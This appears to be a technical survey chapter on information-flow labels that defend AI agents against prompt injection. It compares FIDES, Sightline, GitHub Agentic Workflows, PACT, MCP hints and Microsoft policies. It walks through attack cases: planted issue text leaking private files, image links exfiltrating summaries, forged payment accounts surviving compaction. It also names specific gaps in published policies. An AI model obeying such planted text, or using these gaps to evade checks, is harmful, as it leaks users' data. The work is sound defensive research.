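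Although the screener has an error rate of 19%, the removal step keeps its errors from letting attacks through. Suppose the agent has read a private file labeled (T,H) at the user's request, then a stranger's issue labeled (U,L), and the user now wants a setting in the file corrected. If the screener correctly picks the user's message and the file, the join of their labels is (T,H), the software removes the issue, and the `write_file` call is labeled trusted. If it wrongly adds the issue, the label becomes (U,H) and the user has to answer an unnecessary question. If it overlooks the file, the label is (T,L) and the software removes the file along with the issue, so the model cannot find the setting. Neither mistake gives a trusted label to a call that the model made after reading the issue.

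Planted text might still influence the screener, at least when the screener is a language model that reads the whole conversation. But with four labels, it could at most change which label the software uses. The software keeps every region at or below that label, whether or not the screener classed it as relevant, so the attacker cannot have individual trusted messages removed.

Xu and colleagues estimate influence after the model has responded. Their tool, Sightline, starts from the attention weights of the model that produced the output. For a slot that occupies the set of positions *S* in the prompt, one attention head (one of many parallel units in the model that compute such weights) reads the slot at output step *t* with a total weight of

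*m*ₜ(*S*) = Σ *a*ₜᵢ, summed over all positions *i* in *S*

where *a*ₜᵢ is the weight on position *i*. Xu and colleagues prove that in an ordinary transformer, small changes to a slot can affect the output only through attention. But heavy attention doesn't prove that the model used the text, and very faint attention doesn't prove that it ignored it. In one constructed example, the attention on a slot is about two billionths, yet changing the slot's content reverses the output.

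Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, gives each slot a score, and drops the label of any slot that scores below a threshold. To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues draw one input that truly influenced an output from each of *n* groups of repositories. They choose a tolerable miss rate α and use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, that is the tenth lowest. At this setting, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of the real influences. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call, while asking a language model about each slot took about 13 seconds.

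A miss has worse consequences here than in RTBAS, because the model has already read and used the stranger's text, and Sightline removes the mark that would have shown this. The misses are also unevenly spread. In one analysis with the open model Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 5% overall, but the rate was 10.1% among the fifth of outputs about which the model was most confident. They can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence. The calibration does not protect against someone who designs text to be missed, since the 1% is an average that holds when new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Xu and colleagues report that no attacker's call got past an integrity policy in a test on an agent. Even so, such an estimate is easier to defend for reducing false alarms in an audit than as the only check before a consequential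 call.

### Fixed labels and filtered results

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running coding agents on a repository, avoids rising labels in a different way. The agent's labels are sets of tags that do not change during the run. When a tool returns data that does not fit these labels, the software removes that data before the model sees it.

GitHub Next describes two rules. Let *S* be the set of secrecy tags and *I* the set of integrity tags of an agent, an item it reads or a target it writes to. Then

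- the agent may read an item if *S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent)
- the agent may write to a target if *S*(target) ⊇ *S*(agent) and *I*(target) ⊆ *I*(agent)

Data becomes more restricted as it gains secrecy tags and more trustworthy as it gains integrity tags. The workflow's owner sets the integrity tags by choosing a minimum level. The main levels, from highest to lowest, are "merged" for code that has reached the default branch, "approved" for content from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" for content from other contributors, and "none" for content from people with no history in the project. Merged code has to carry the tags of the lower levels as well as its own so that the subset test follows this ranking.

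For example, an agent whose minimum integrity is "approved" might run a search that returns two issues, one from a collaborator and one from an outside contributor. The read rule requires an issue's integrity tags to include all of the agent's. The outside contributor's issue lacks the "approved" tag, so the software removes it and gives the agent only the collaborator's issue.

An agent with the secrecy tag `repo:myorg/web-app` is permitted to read that private repository. The write rule forbids this agent from commenting on a public issue, because the issue has no secrecy tags and therefore lacks the agent's tag. At the time of GitHub Next's description, the software only tracked secrecy tags and did not yet enforce this part of the rule.

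The code that compares the sets does not depend on what the tags mean. A separate component, called a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags, for example by checking an author's relationship to the repository. To connect another service, such as another company's issue tracker, developers would write a new guard and leave the comparison code unchanged.

With this design, one bad issue cannot restrict the rest of the run, because it never enters the context. But the agent cannot read that issue at all, which is awkward for triage. GitHub Next suggests a minimum of "unapproved" for triage agents that should read community reports but not those of anonymous newcomers. The agent would then miss a new user's first bug report, which may be the one a maintainer wants sorted. The agent also has low integrity before it has read anything, whereas FIDES keeps the triage agent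 at (T,L) until a stranger's text reaches the model. Fixed labels suit a job whose inputs the owner can predict, such as reviewing merged code, better than one that has to start with whatever strangers send.

### Labels in stored memory

Many agents save notes or results for later use. In Costa and colleagues' model, any record that a tool writes gets a label, so in principle a note in memory can be treated like a file. For this to work, the software has to store the label with the note and restore both together.

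*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) shows how confidential data can leak when its labels don't persist between sessions. On the first day, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory. Three days later, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. If the labels existed only during the first session, nothing marks the forecast as confidential in the second. Cai and colleagues count this as a failure of FIDES, but it is better described as a gap in the software's record-keeping, because FIDES's rules would cover the case if the labels outlasted the session. Their tool reconstructs such paths from logs after a run, so it can reveal a leak but not stop it.

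Storing the label only partly solves the problem if the planner then reads the stored text. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the planner read the saved text, the malicious instruction could steer Tuesday's plan. If the system also labeled the planner's context, all of Tuesday's run would be untrusted.

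SPA therefore stores each result as a value, its pair of labels, and a description. The planner receives only the description, which an earlier planner wrote without access to the value. The planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and SPA then works out the labels for the whole plan in advance. When a step retrieves the invoice, the invoice's labels from Monday come with it, so the account number is still untrusted when the plan passes it to the payment tool. If the plan uses an untrusted value to choose between two branches, every step in both branches becomes untrusted.

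Descriptions are enough for most reuse. Girrens and Wang split existing test tasks into several requests, so that later requests needed earlier results. When the needed result was in memory, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them. The rates fall to 73.4% and 80.1% when they include cases where the earlier request failed to save anything. These figures measure whether agents can find labeled memories, not security. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests poisoned memory.

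### Labels when software summarises the context

A long run can exceed the amount of text that a model accepts. The agent's software then performs compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier conversation and the run continues from the summary. The propagation rules treat the summary like any other model response, so its label is the join of the labels of everything it summarises. Compaction at (U,H) therefore produces a (U,H) summary, and the same restrictions still apply.

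Current agents do not store summaries in a way that makes them easy to label. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a user message. The compaction code of eight other agent programs and frameworks does the same. A label tracker that assigns labels by message role and treats user messages as (T,L) by default would mark a summary of strangers' issues and private files as trusted and public.

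Fei and colleagues studied systems that derive a list of permitted actions from the user's request, rather than label trackers. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different account without any instruction. After a leading model compacted the context, the derived policy permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies derived from the user's own words never permitted that payment.

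A better summary would not solve this. The summarising models often flagged planted instructions, but rarely planted data, which looks like any other record. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for every system that has only the text to go by. Let *p*_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

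The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if they are statistically identical. An attacker who imitates real records perfectly brings it to 0, and the system then accepts forged values as often as real ones. The system therefore has to carry information about who wrote a value alongside the text, as it does with an integrity label.

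Fei and colleagues address this by giving the agent and the permission check different inputs. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies it word for word through every compaction. The agent continues to work from the summary, but the permission check reads only the tagged messages and permits no calls if any tagged message is missing, altered or out of order. A label tracker could use the same separation to keep the user's messages at (T,L) while the summary takes the join. It would also need to protect against changes to files that an agent can edit and the software later loads as user messages, such as a project's instruction file. Otherwise, text that the agent writes there in one session can return in the next as the user's own words.

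## The permission rule for each label

When the model requests a tool call, the software already has one label for the decision to make the call and one for each argument. The policy engine compares these labels with limits a developer has set for the tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, gives a form of this comparison that covers both integrity and confidentiality.

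Suppose a tool *f* takes the arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Let ℓ be the label of the decision and ℓᵢ the label of argument *a*ᵢ. The policy sets a highest acceptable label for each, π_f for the decision and πᵢ for the argument. The call complies if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *a*ᵢ

Each limit is a pair of labels, with integrity first and confidentiality second. If either label is ⊤, the top of its lattice, it restricts nothing, because every label in that lattice is at or below ⊤.

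### The two rules

The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the decision to make it, and any argument that must be trusted, has a trusted integrity label. Its limits are

π_f = (T, ⊤), and πₓ = (T, ⊤) for each argument *x* that must be trusted

The confidentiality half is ⊤ throughout, so secrecy makes no difference to this rule.

The permitted-flow rule allows a call only if every recipient may read the data being sent. For a call send(*R*, *d*), which sends the data *d* to the set of recipients *R*, the limit is

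π_d = (⊤, *R*)

Here the integrity half is ⊤, so a stranger may have written the data or prompted the call. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read *d*, the rule requires *R* ⊆ *S*. With only two levels of secrecy, the rule lets public data go anywhere and secret data only to destinations cleared for secrets.

Costa and colleagues write this condition as *S* ⊑ *R*. In their order, a smaller set of readers is higher, so *S* ⊑ *R* means *S* ⊇ *R*. Suppose only Alex may read a text and the agent wants to send it to Alex and Marco. If a programmer mistook ⊑ for ⊆, the policy would test whether {Alex} ⊆ {Alex, Marco}, which is true, and let the agent send Marco the text. The correct test, {Alex, Marco} ⊆ {Alex}, fails. The same mistake would also stop the agent from sending a public announcement to one person.

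In Alex's inbox, a reply based on both Priya's and Marco's emails has *S* = {Alex}, so the test fails for *R* = {Marco}. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, *S* would be {Alex, Marco} and the test would pass.

The test also stops a reply that only thanks Priya for the figures, if the agent writes it after reading both emails. If the agent had answered her before opening Marco's email, *S* would have been {Alex, Priya} and the reply would have passed. An agent that handles each email in a fresh context will therefore interrupt Alex less often than one that reads the whole inbox first.

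### Why each argument needs its own label

For a tool such as `send_message(recipient, message)`, Costa and colleagues suggest that the decision to call it and the recipient should come from a trusted context, while the message may depend on untrusted content such as web search results. If the message also had to come from a trusted context, the agent could never send anyone those results.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single verdict on all the arguments cannot achieve this. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. Normally, the recipient is trusted and the body is untrusted. In an attack, text on the page also supplies the recipient, so the recipient is untrusted too. The two calls differ only in the recipient's label. A policy that refuses any call with an untrusted argument blocks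 both emails, and a policy that tolerates untrusted arguments permits both.

Fan and colleagues count FIDES among the systems that judge a call as a whole. This is unfair to the design of FIDES, since the `send_message` example comes from the FIDES paper, but it is more accurate for the policies Costa and colleagues wrote. Their trusted-action rule, as generally stated, requires every argument to be trusted, which would stop the triage agent from logging a summary of a stranger's issue. Their experiments used a looser version that checks only the decision to call the tool. Under that version, a planner that has never read an emailed invoice could still pass its account number, hidden in a variable, to a payment tool. Kolluri and colleagues avoid both problems by letting the developer name the arguments that must be trusted.

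Someone still has to choose those arguments. PACT, the monitor that Fan and colleagues built, gives each argument one of six roles:

- target, such as a recipient, web address, file path or account
- command, such as a shell command or a database query to execute
- credential, such as a password
- content, such as the body of a message
- selector, which picks out an object
- control, such as a flag that changes how the tool behaves

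PACT accepts outside text as content but refuses it as a target, command or credential. It can assign these roles automatically from the names and descriptions of the arguments, and it chooses the cautious option when these are unclear. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time. That is useful for a first draft of a policy, but a developer should check the result, because if an account number were assigned the role of content, outside text could set the account number for a payment.

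An argument's role can depend on the value of another argument. In `write_file(path, body)`, `body` is content if `path` points to a log, but it is effectively a command if `path` points to the configuration of the automated builds. Any fixed role for `body` would be wrong in one of these cases. In Microsoft's sample code for the triage agent, `write_file` refuses an untrusted context regardless of the path.

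Even when a policy checks the arguments, it still needs to check the decision. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT does not address attacks in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills it with trusted values. For example, a user might name a file and ask for a summary, and a planted instruction might then lead the agent to delete that file. The file name came from the user, but the trusted-action rule blocks the call because an untrusted context produced the decision to delete.

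A trusted label also does not make an argument's value correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, warns that legitimate tools become unsafe when their arguments come from untrusted sources or when the model generates them incorrectly. A label can reveal only an untrusted source. The survey therefore treats an argument's origin as one part of a longer record that also covers the tool's output and its later use.

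### Sorting the tools

A developer who wants to apply the rules has to decide, for each tool, whether an attacker could do harm by triggering it and whether it sends data to anyone outside the agent. A tool is consequential if the first is true and an egress tool if the second is. The triage agent's tools sort as follows:

| Tool | Consequential? | Egress? | Rule it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | no | no | none |
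| `read_file` | no | no | none |
| `write_file` | yes | if outsiders can read the repository | trusted action, plus permitted flow for a public repository |
| `post_comment` | depends on what a false comment could do | yes | permitted flow, perhaps also trusted action |

Microsoft's sample code limits `post_comment` to public data. In a post about the same agent, Microsoft (2026) describes a stricter rule that blocks `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope. The stricter rule also stops an attacker from making the project publish a false statement using only public text. But after reading a stranger's issue, the planner cannot answer it without help from a person or a quarantined model, and answering issues is part of the agent's job.

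Costa and colleagues sorted 27 tools in their experiments with office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and gave 21 of them the trusted-action rule alone. Most of these 21 make changes, such as deleting an email, booking a hotel or sending money, but some only retrieve a user's personal details. The other six send messages, append to files, create calendar events or add participants to an event, and their policies also take permitted flow into account.

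Which tools need the trusted-action rule depends on the environment. Kolluri and colleagues tested a browser agent with 12 tools and applied the rule to seven of them, including clicking, typing, opening an address and going back a page. They did not restrict hovering, scrolling, opening or closing a tab, or stopping. They justify this only for sites like Reddit and GitLab, where they assume attackers cannot change how the site behaves. On a page that an attacker controls, moving the pointer over a picture could run a program, so hovering might need the rule too.

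### Reads, links and groups

A web search is a read, but it also sends the query outside the agent. If the triage agent reads a private configuration file and then searches the web for an error message from that file, the query contains private data. The developer has to treat the search as an egress tool and allow only public queries. Once the private file is in the context, this limit blocks harmless queries as well as those containing a password, which is a reason to keep the file in a variable.

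The argument name `query` also shows why names are a poor guide to risk. A query to a web search engine discloses its text to outsiders, so it needs a confidentiality limit. A query to an internal database needs an integrity limit because it can delete every record, even if it discloses nothing. Fan and colleagues list `query` among the ambiguous names that PACT handles cautiously.

Displaying a link can send data. Suppose a hijacked agent writes a message containing an image whose web address includes a password. When a colleague opens the message, their software tries to load the image and sends the attacker's server a request containing the password. A check of the named recipient can pass because the colleague may be allowed to read the password.

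The set *R* therefore has to include whoever runs the server. Microsoft suggests treating a rendered link as a public channel unless it leads to a host on an approved list. Costa and colleagues instead judged links by where they came from, and in their experiments blocked any message that contained an untrusted link. An approved list lets an agent pass on a stranger's link to a well-known site, but someone has to maintain the list and make sure that no approved host forwards requests elsewhere.

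The agent's final answer can also contain such a link, but it is not a tool call. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential in their basic scheme, so the policy engine never examines them. They note that the software can check every step the planner proposes, including the answer. An application that displays images in answers needs this broader check.

A call that sends a message to a group specifies the channel but not its members. Microsoft's example policy for its chat program Teams therefore fetches the channel's member list and removes everyone whom the message's label permits to read it. If anyone is left, the message would disclose data to people outside the label, and the policy can list them in a question to the user. Policies may use only read-only tools with no outside contact for such lookups, so the check itself doesn't change or leak anything. The check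 covers only the members at the time of sending, so someone who joins later and can scroll back will see messages that nobody cleared for them.

Costa and colleagues infer *S*, the set of people permitted to read an email, from its sender and recipients, although the email may since have been shared more widely. If so, *S* is too small, and the agent will at worst ask an unnecessary question. If *R*, the set of people who would receive the data, is too small, for instance because one address is a mailing list, the agent will leak the data. When developers cannot determine one of these sets exactly, they should underestimate *S* or overestimate *R*.

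Some tools disclose data that does not appear in their arguments. A call to share a file may contain only the file's name and a colleague's address, and both can be public even if the file is secret. To apply the permitted-flow rule, the software has to look up the label of the file itself. Adding a person to a channel similarly discloses the existing messages to a new reader.

### Deriving rules from tool hints

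Writing a policy for every tool is a lot of work, and an agent may use tools from several servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) already lets servers describe their tools with four yes-or-no hints. Three of them bear on permissions:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it.
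- `openWorldHint` means that it deals with external entities, as a web search does.

The fourth, `idempotentHint`, concerns whether a repeated call is safe. Microsoft suggests rules for three combinations:

| Hints | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| read-only, not open-world | always allow |
| read-only, open-world | allow only if all arguments are public |
| destructive | may always warrant review by the user |

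Microsoft adds that software can infer cautious labels for results in a similar way. It would assume that every argument may flow into the result, and mark results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.

The second row of the table handles the web search correctly, but none of the three rows covers `post_comment`, the tool that matters most in the GitHub attack. Posting a comment is not read-only, and it is not destructive either, since it only adds something. A server that describes the tool accurately will therefore give it a combination that Microsoft's examples have no rule for. Developers would have to add one, and the natural choice is to apply the permitted-flow rule to every open-world tool that makes additions. For `write_file`, the mapping is too strict, because it requires review of every destructive call regardless of the integrity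 label. The user would have to approve a typo correction even when no stranger had influenced it.

`openWorldHint` also combines whether a tool's arguments reach outsiders with whether its results may contain outsiders' text, which the labels track separately. Both are true of a web search, but a search of the user's own mailbox returns outsiders' text without sending them the query. If the hint is on for mailbox searches, the mapping blocks them after the agent has read anything private, and if it is off, the mapping doesn't mark their results as untrusted. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, based on gaps they found when running MCP in production.

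A malicious server can supply a hint that a tool is read-only when the tool actually deletes files, so the Model Context Protocol requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. Tools without hints count as modifying, destructive and open-world by default, so Microsoft's mapping would send every call to such tools to the user. Many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, the Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or running the tool in a sandbox (an enclosed environment).

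### What each rule misses on its own

The permitted-flow rule limits what an attacker can learn but doesn't stop the attacker from causing other harm. Deleting an email has no recipients, and an empty set is a subset of every set, so the rule can never block the deletion. The rule would also allow the attack on the build configuration, which exposes no secret. Costa and colleagues found that their experimental policies let through some milder attacks. An attacker could have the agent create a calendar event with no participants, or post a message without links to a Slack channel whose members were all already allowed to see the content.

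The trusted-action rule has the opposite gap. Suppose Alex's company treats authenticated email from colleagues as trusted. Priya's and Marco's emails would then leave the context trusted, and the rule would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. Costa and colleagues argue that disclosures from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional, because no outsider influenced them. That assumption is reasonable when the user has asked for the disclosure, but less reasonable when the model has misunderstood what Alex wanted, which their threat model allows for. In their experiments, the trusted-action rule was the only rule applied to sharing a file and publishing a web page, so the software would not have stopped a model that made this mistake with a confidential document.

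Some errors pass both rules. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the model deletes the wrong file, the deletion passes because the context is trusted and no data leaves. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim that these checks can replace human approval only when the approval is meant to stop attacks. An organisation that requires approval to catch the model's own mistakes, or to comply with a regulation, still needs a person to look at the call.

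## Combining the two rules in one decision

A single call to a tool that publishes text can violate both integrity and confidentiality, because a stranger may have caused the post and the post may contain a secret. A developer can apply one rule, require both, or accept any call that passes either.

### Five policies for a public post

Suppose the agent uses the simple planner, so the decision to post and the text of the post both have the context label, and the tool publishes to everyone, as `post_comment` does in a public repository. The trusted-action rule then passes whenever the context is trusted, and the permitted-flow rule passes whenever the context is public. The last column shows a policy that uses a single "tainted" mark for both untrusted and secret data.

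| Context label | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | Both rules | Either rule | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T,L) | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| (U,L) | refuse | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
| (T,H) | allow | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse |
| (U,H) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

All five policies block the post at (U,H), the triage agent's context label after it has read a stranger's issue and a private file, so any of them would stop the attack that publishes the file. They differ at (U,L), where the agent has read strangers' text but no secrets, and at (T,H), where it has read a secret but nothing a stranger could have influenced.

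The single mark leads to the same decisions as requiring both rules. With two labels, a developer can require both rules for one tool and choose something looser for another, while a developer with one mark has to use it for every tool or ignore it.

The table lists every sensible policy for these four labels. A policy that accepts a label should also accept every lower label, since lower labels carry fewer restrictions. Only six sets of the four labels do this. The empty set disables the tool, the full set leaves it unchecked, and the other four are in the table.

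The results differ for `write_file` in a private repository whose readers may already see everything the agent has read. The write discloses nothing new, so the permitted-flow rule always passes and the decision depends only on integrity. The trusted-action rule allows the call only at (T,L) and (T,H), and requiring both rules gives the same result. Accepting either rule would allow the call in all four contexts, including the one in which a stranger's issue leads the agent to overwrite the build configuration. A policy with a single mark would wrongly refuse the call at (T,H).

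### Releasing secrets only on a trusted decision

Costa and colleagues describe the "either" policy as a form of robust declassification, a term they take from a 2004 paper by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic. Declassification is the deliberate release of data to people its confidentiality label excludes. It is robust if an attacker cannot cause or influence it. The agent may therefore include a secret in the public post only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to post.

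All five policies meet this requirement in the simple setting of the table. The permitted-flow rule, the combination of both rules and the single mark meet it because they never release a secret, and the trusted-action rule meets it because it refuses every untrusted context. "Either" refuses only (U,H), where an attacker could cause a leak, so it is the most permissive policy that meets the requirement.

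A maintainer might ask the triage agent to read a private release plan and then announce under a public issue which version will contain a fix. If the agent already knows the issue's number and reads only the plan, its context is (T,H). "Either" lets it post the announcement, because the maintainer asked for it and no stranger's text was present. If the agent also reads the issue, its context becomes (U,H) and the policy blocks the same announcement, because the software cannot determine whether the maintainer's request or something in the issue led to it.

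"Either" still gives an attacker some power at (U,L). A planted paragraph could make the agent announce that the maintainers have abandoned the project, and the policy would allow it because a false statement built from public text discloses nothing. In Alex's inbox, an outsider could send a malicious email to both Alex and Priya and have the agent write to Priya to cancel a meeting. If the agent has read only that email, Priya is allowed to see everything the message draws on, so the message passes the permitted-flow rule.

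The injected Slack messages that got past Costa and colleagues' policies were of this kind. The researchers do not count these messages as failures and point out that a stricter policy could block them. Whether a developer should allow such messages depends on what recipients do with them. A false message from Alex's agent will seem to come from Alex, which makes it more dangerous than the same words from a stranger.

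### The case for requiring both

A policy that requires an action to satisfy both rules would block the maintainer's announcement, even though the maintainer knowingly chose to share private information. It would also block an ordinary reply to a bug report once the planner has read the report.

In exchange, a wrong label does less damage. Suppose the agent's context should be (U,H), but one data source has the wrong label:

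- If the software marks the stranger's text as trusted, it sees (T,H). The "either" policy publishes the secret, and so does the trusted-action rule.
- If the software marks the private file as public, it sees (U,L). The "either" policy again publishes the secret, and so does the permitted-flow rule.

Requiring both rules would refuse the post in each case. The secret would then leak only if both labels were wrong, whereas one wrong label is enough under "either". Such mistakes are realistic, since Microsoft's summary of the GitHub labels and GitHub's own package differ on whether issues in private repositories are trusted. The summary says they are, so an agent that followed it would reach (T,H) after reading a malicious private issue, and "either" would then let it post that repository's contents in public.

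The choice for each tool therefore depends on what could go wrong and how far the developer trusts the labels:

| Policy | Tools it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action alone | tools that change something without disclosing anything new | deleting an email, writing to a private repository |
| Permitted flow alone | tools that send data out but do little harm if a stranger triggers them | searching the web |
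| Either rule | messaging tools, when users often share private data on purpose or answer outsiders | email, chat |
| Both rules | tools that publish in the owner's name or give people new access, when a mistake would be hard to undo | announcing a release, adding someone to a channel with a long history |

For `post_comment`, permitted flow alone is reasonable if a false comment would do little harm and maintainers never need the agent to publish private details. If they do, "either" is more suitable. A project whose users treat the agent's comments as official advice has a reason to require both.

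### One limit per tool cannot express "either"

The comparison in Kolluri and colleagues' work gives a tool a highest acceptable label. If the call has a single label ℓ and the limit is π, the policy accepts the set

{ℓ : ℓ ⊑ π}

This set always has one highest element, π itself. For a public post, the limit is (T,H) under the trusted-action rule, (U,L) under the permitted-flow rule, and (T,L) under both.

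The "either" policy accepts (T,L), (U,L) and (T,H). This set has two maximal elements, (U,L) and (T,H), because no other label in the set is above them and neither is above the other. Suppose some limit π accepted both. Then

(T,H) ⊑ π and (U,L) ⊑ π, so (T,H) ⊔ (U,L) = (U,H) ⊑ π

The last step follows from the definition of the join, so any single limit that accepts the two harmless cases also accepts the dangerous one.

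Separate limits for the decision and the text cannot enforce "either". The rule must accept an untrusted decision to post public text, so the limit on the decision must allow U. It must also accept a trusted decision to post secret text, so the limit on the text must allow H. Because the software checks the two limits independently, it would then also accept an untrusted decision to post secret text, which "either" should reject.

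A developer can solve this with two limits joined by "or". If *R* is the set of people who will receive the data, the call passes if

ℓ ⊑ (T, ⊤) or ℓ ⊑ (⊤, *R*)

To support "either", a system therefore needs a policy language that can express this "or". A form with one box for the highest integrity label and one for the highest confidentiality label can't express it.

### The combined policies in FIDES

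In their experiments, Costa and colleagues gave the permissive combination ("either") to five tools, which send emails, direct messages and channel messages, create calendar events, and append text to files. They gave the restrictive one ("both") only to the tool that adds participants to an existing calendar event. A plausible reason is that adding a participant shows that person details that someone wrote earlier for other people. Sharing a file has a similar effect, but they gave the file-sharing tool only the trusted-action rule, so the assignments are worth checking before a developer copies them.

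In the experiments, the ban on untrusted links is part of the permitted-flow check, so a message that contains such a link fails even if all its recipients may read the text. The permissive policy then applies the trusted-action check, which in these experiments covers only the decision to call the tool. A call from a trusted context can therefore still include an untrusted link.

This matters when FIDES hides data in variables. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack:

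1. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES stores in variables. The context stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary. One email contains a planted instruction to end the summary with an image whose web address includes text from the other two.
3. The quarantined model follows the instruction. Its answer goes into a new variable with an untrusted label.
4. The planner sends the variable to the colleague. The link fails the permitted-flow check, but the decision to send passes the trusted-action check, so the policy allows the call.
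5. If the colleague's software loads the image, the attacker's server receives the text.

The restrictive policy would have blocked this message because it contains a link. Applying the link ban to every message, regardless of which rule the call satisfies, would also close the gap while still allowing ordinary summaries. With their policies in force, Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections in their benchmark. They did not count attacks that only altered text, such as one that told the model to recommend a particular place, because these neither redirected the planner nor disclosed confidential data. The attack on the summary does not change the planner's tool calls either, but it does disclose data.

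The example also shows that the policy only partly qualifies as robust declassification. The attacker neither caused the agent to send the message nor chose its recipient, but did influence what the message disclosed. To prevent this, the software would have to check the integrity of the message as well as the integrity of the decision to send it. It would then also block an honest summary of strangers' emails whenever the summary contained something its recipient was not yet allowed to read.

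### Allow, ask or deny in Microsoft Teams

Microsoft publishes a policy for a tool that posts to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. The policy is in Rego, a language for writing access rules, and runs through these tests in order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, if every channel member may read the message, allow it.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the members who would see information their label excludes them from.
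4. If none of these tests gives an answer, deny the call.

This is the "either" policy with each refusal in the decision table replaced by a question to the user. Microsoft describes it as robust declassification because a prompt injection cannot trigger the release of restricted data without the user's consent.

A sample tool call from the same work shows why the policy needs separate labels for the call and its content. The message announces that a new model will come out on Friday. The call as a whole is untrusted, but the message text is trusted and only two people may read it. An agent could produce this combination by storing the text in a variable and then reading something from a stranger. Because the context is untrusted, the first test fails. If the channel contains only the two permitted readers, the second test passes and the message goes out. If a third person is in the channel,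 the policy triggers a prompt to the user that names that person.

The policy almost never denies a call outright. Its third test checks whether the number of excluded members is at least zero, which is true of any count. The final "deny" can therefore apply only if the software cannot compute that number. A developer who adapts the policy should test what happens when the member lookup fails. If the failed lookup returned an empty list, the policy would count no excluded members and the second test would allow the message.

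The first test also skips the check on readers whenever the context is trusted, so it has the same weakness as the trusted-action rule. If Alex's company treats colleagues' email as trusted, the agent may post Priya's sales figures without asking, even to a channel that includes Marco. To catch accidental leaks like this, a developer could make the policy require the user's approval whenever the channel includes someone who isn't allowed to read the data, even in a trusted context.

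### The settings in Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has two settings for each tool instead of a policy language. According to Microsoft's documentation, `accepts_untrusted=False` blocks the tool when the context is untrusted, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` sets the highest confidentiality level at which the tool may run. The levels are public, private and user identity, which covers the most sensitive personal data and credentials.

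Together, the two settings form one highest acceptable label. They can express the trusted-action rule, the permitted-flow rule or both, but not "either". The sample triage agent uses one setting on each of its two riskier tools. If a tool without an `accepts_untrusted` setting may run in any context, its calls come out as follows, with H standing for private data:

| Tool | Setting in the sample | (T,L) | (U,L) | (T,H) | (U,H) |
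|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | on a list of tools allowed in untrusted contexts | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| `read_file` | none | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| `write_file` | refuses untrusted contexts | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
| `post_comment` | accepts public data only | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |

In the planted-issue attack, the context is already labeled (U,H) when the agent tries to post the file of secrets. The software refuses `post_comment` because the context is private. If the footer asks for a change to the build configuration instead, the software refuses `write_file` because the context is untrusted. The sample also turns on an option that sends both refusals to a person as approval requests.

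Microsoft's blog post about this agent is inconsistent about `post_comment`. Its introduction gives the stricter rule, that any untrusted content in scope blocks the tool, but a later paragraph matches the code, which restricts only confidentiality. The documentation's phrase "untrusted/private content" could mean that either property is enough for a refusal or that both are necessary.

The list of tools allowed in untrusted contexts, which contains only `read_issue` in the sample, could explain the stricter wording. If the software refused every unlisted tool once the context was untrusted, it would refuse `post_comment` after the agent read any stranger's issue. But it would also refuse `read_file`, which the agent may call after reading the malicious issue, according to both the blog post and the documentation. Their account of the attack therefore fits the table above better than it fits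 the stricter rule.

A developer can avoid the ambiguity by setting `accepts_untrusted` explicitly. Adding `accepts_untrusted=False` to `post_comment` would apply both rules, so the tool would be allowed only at (T,L). To let the agent answer strangers, the developer could put `post_comment` on the list and keep the public-data limit. The developer could then open a harmless test issue to confirm that the agent's reply goes out.

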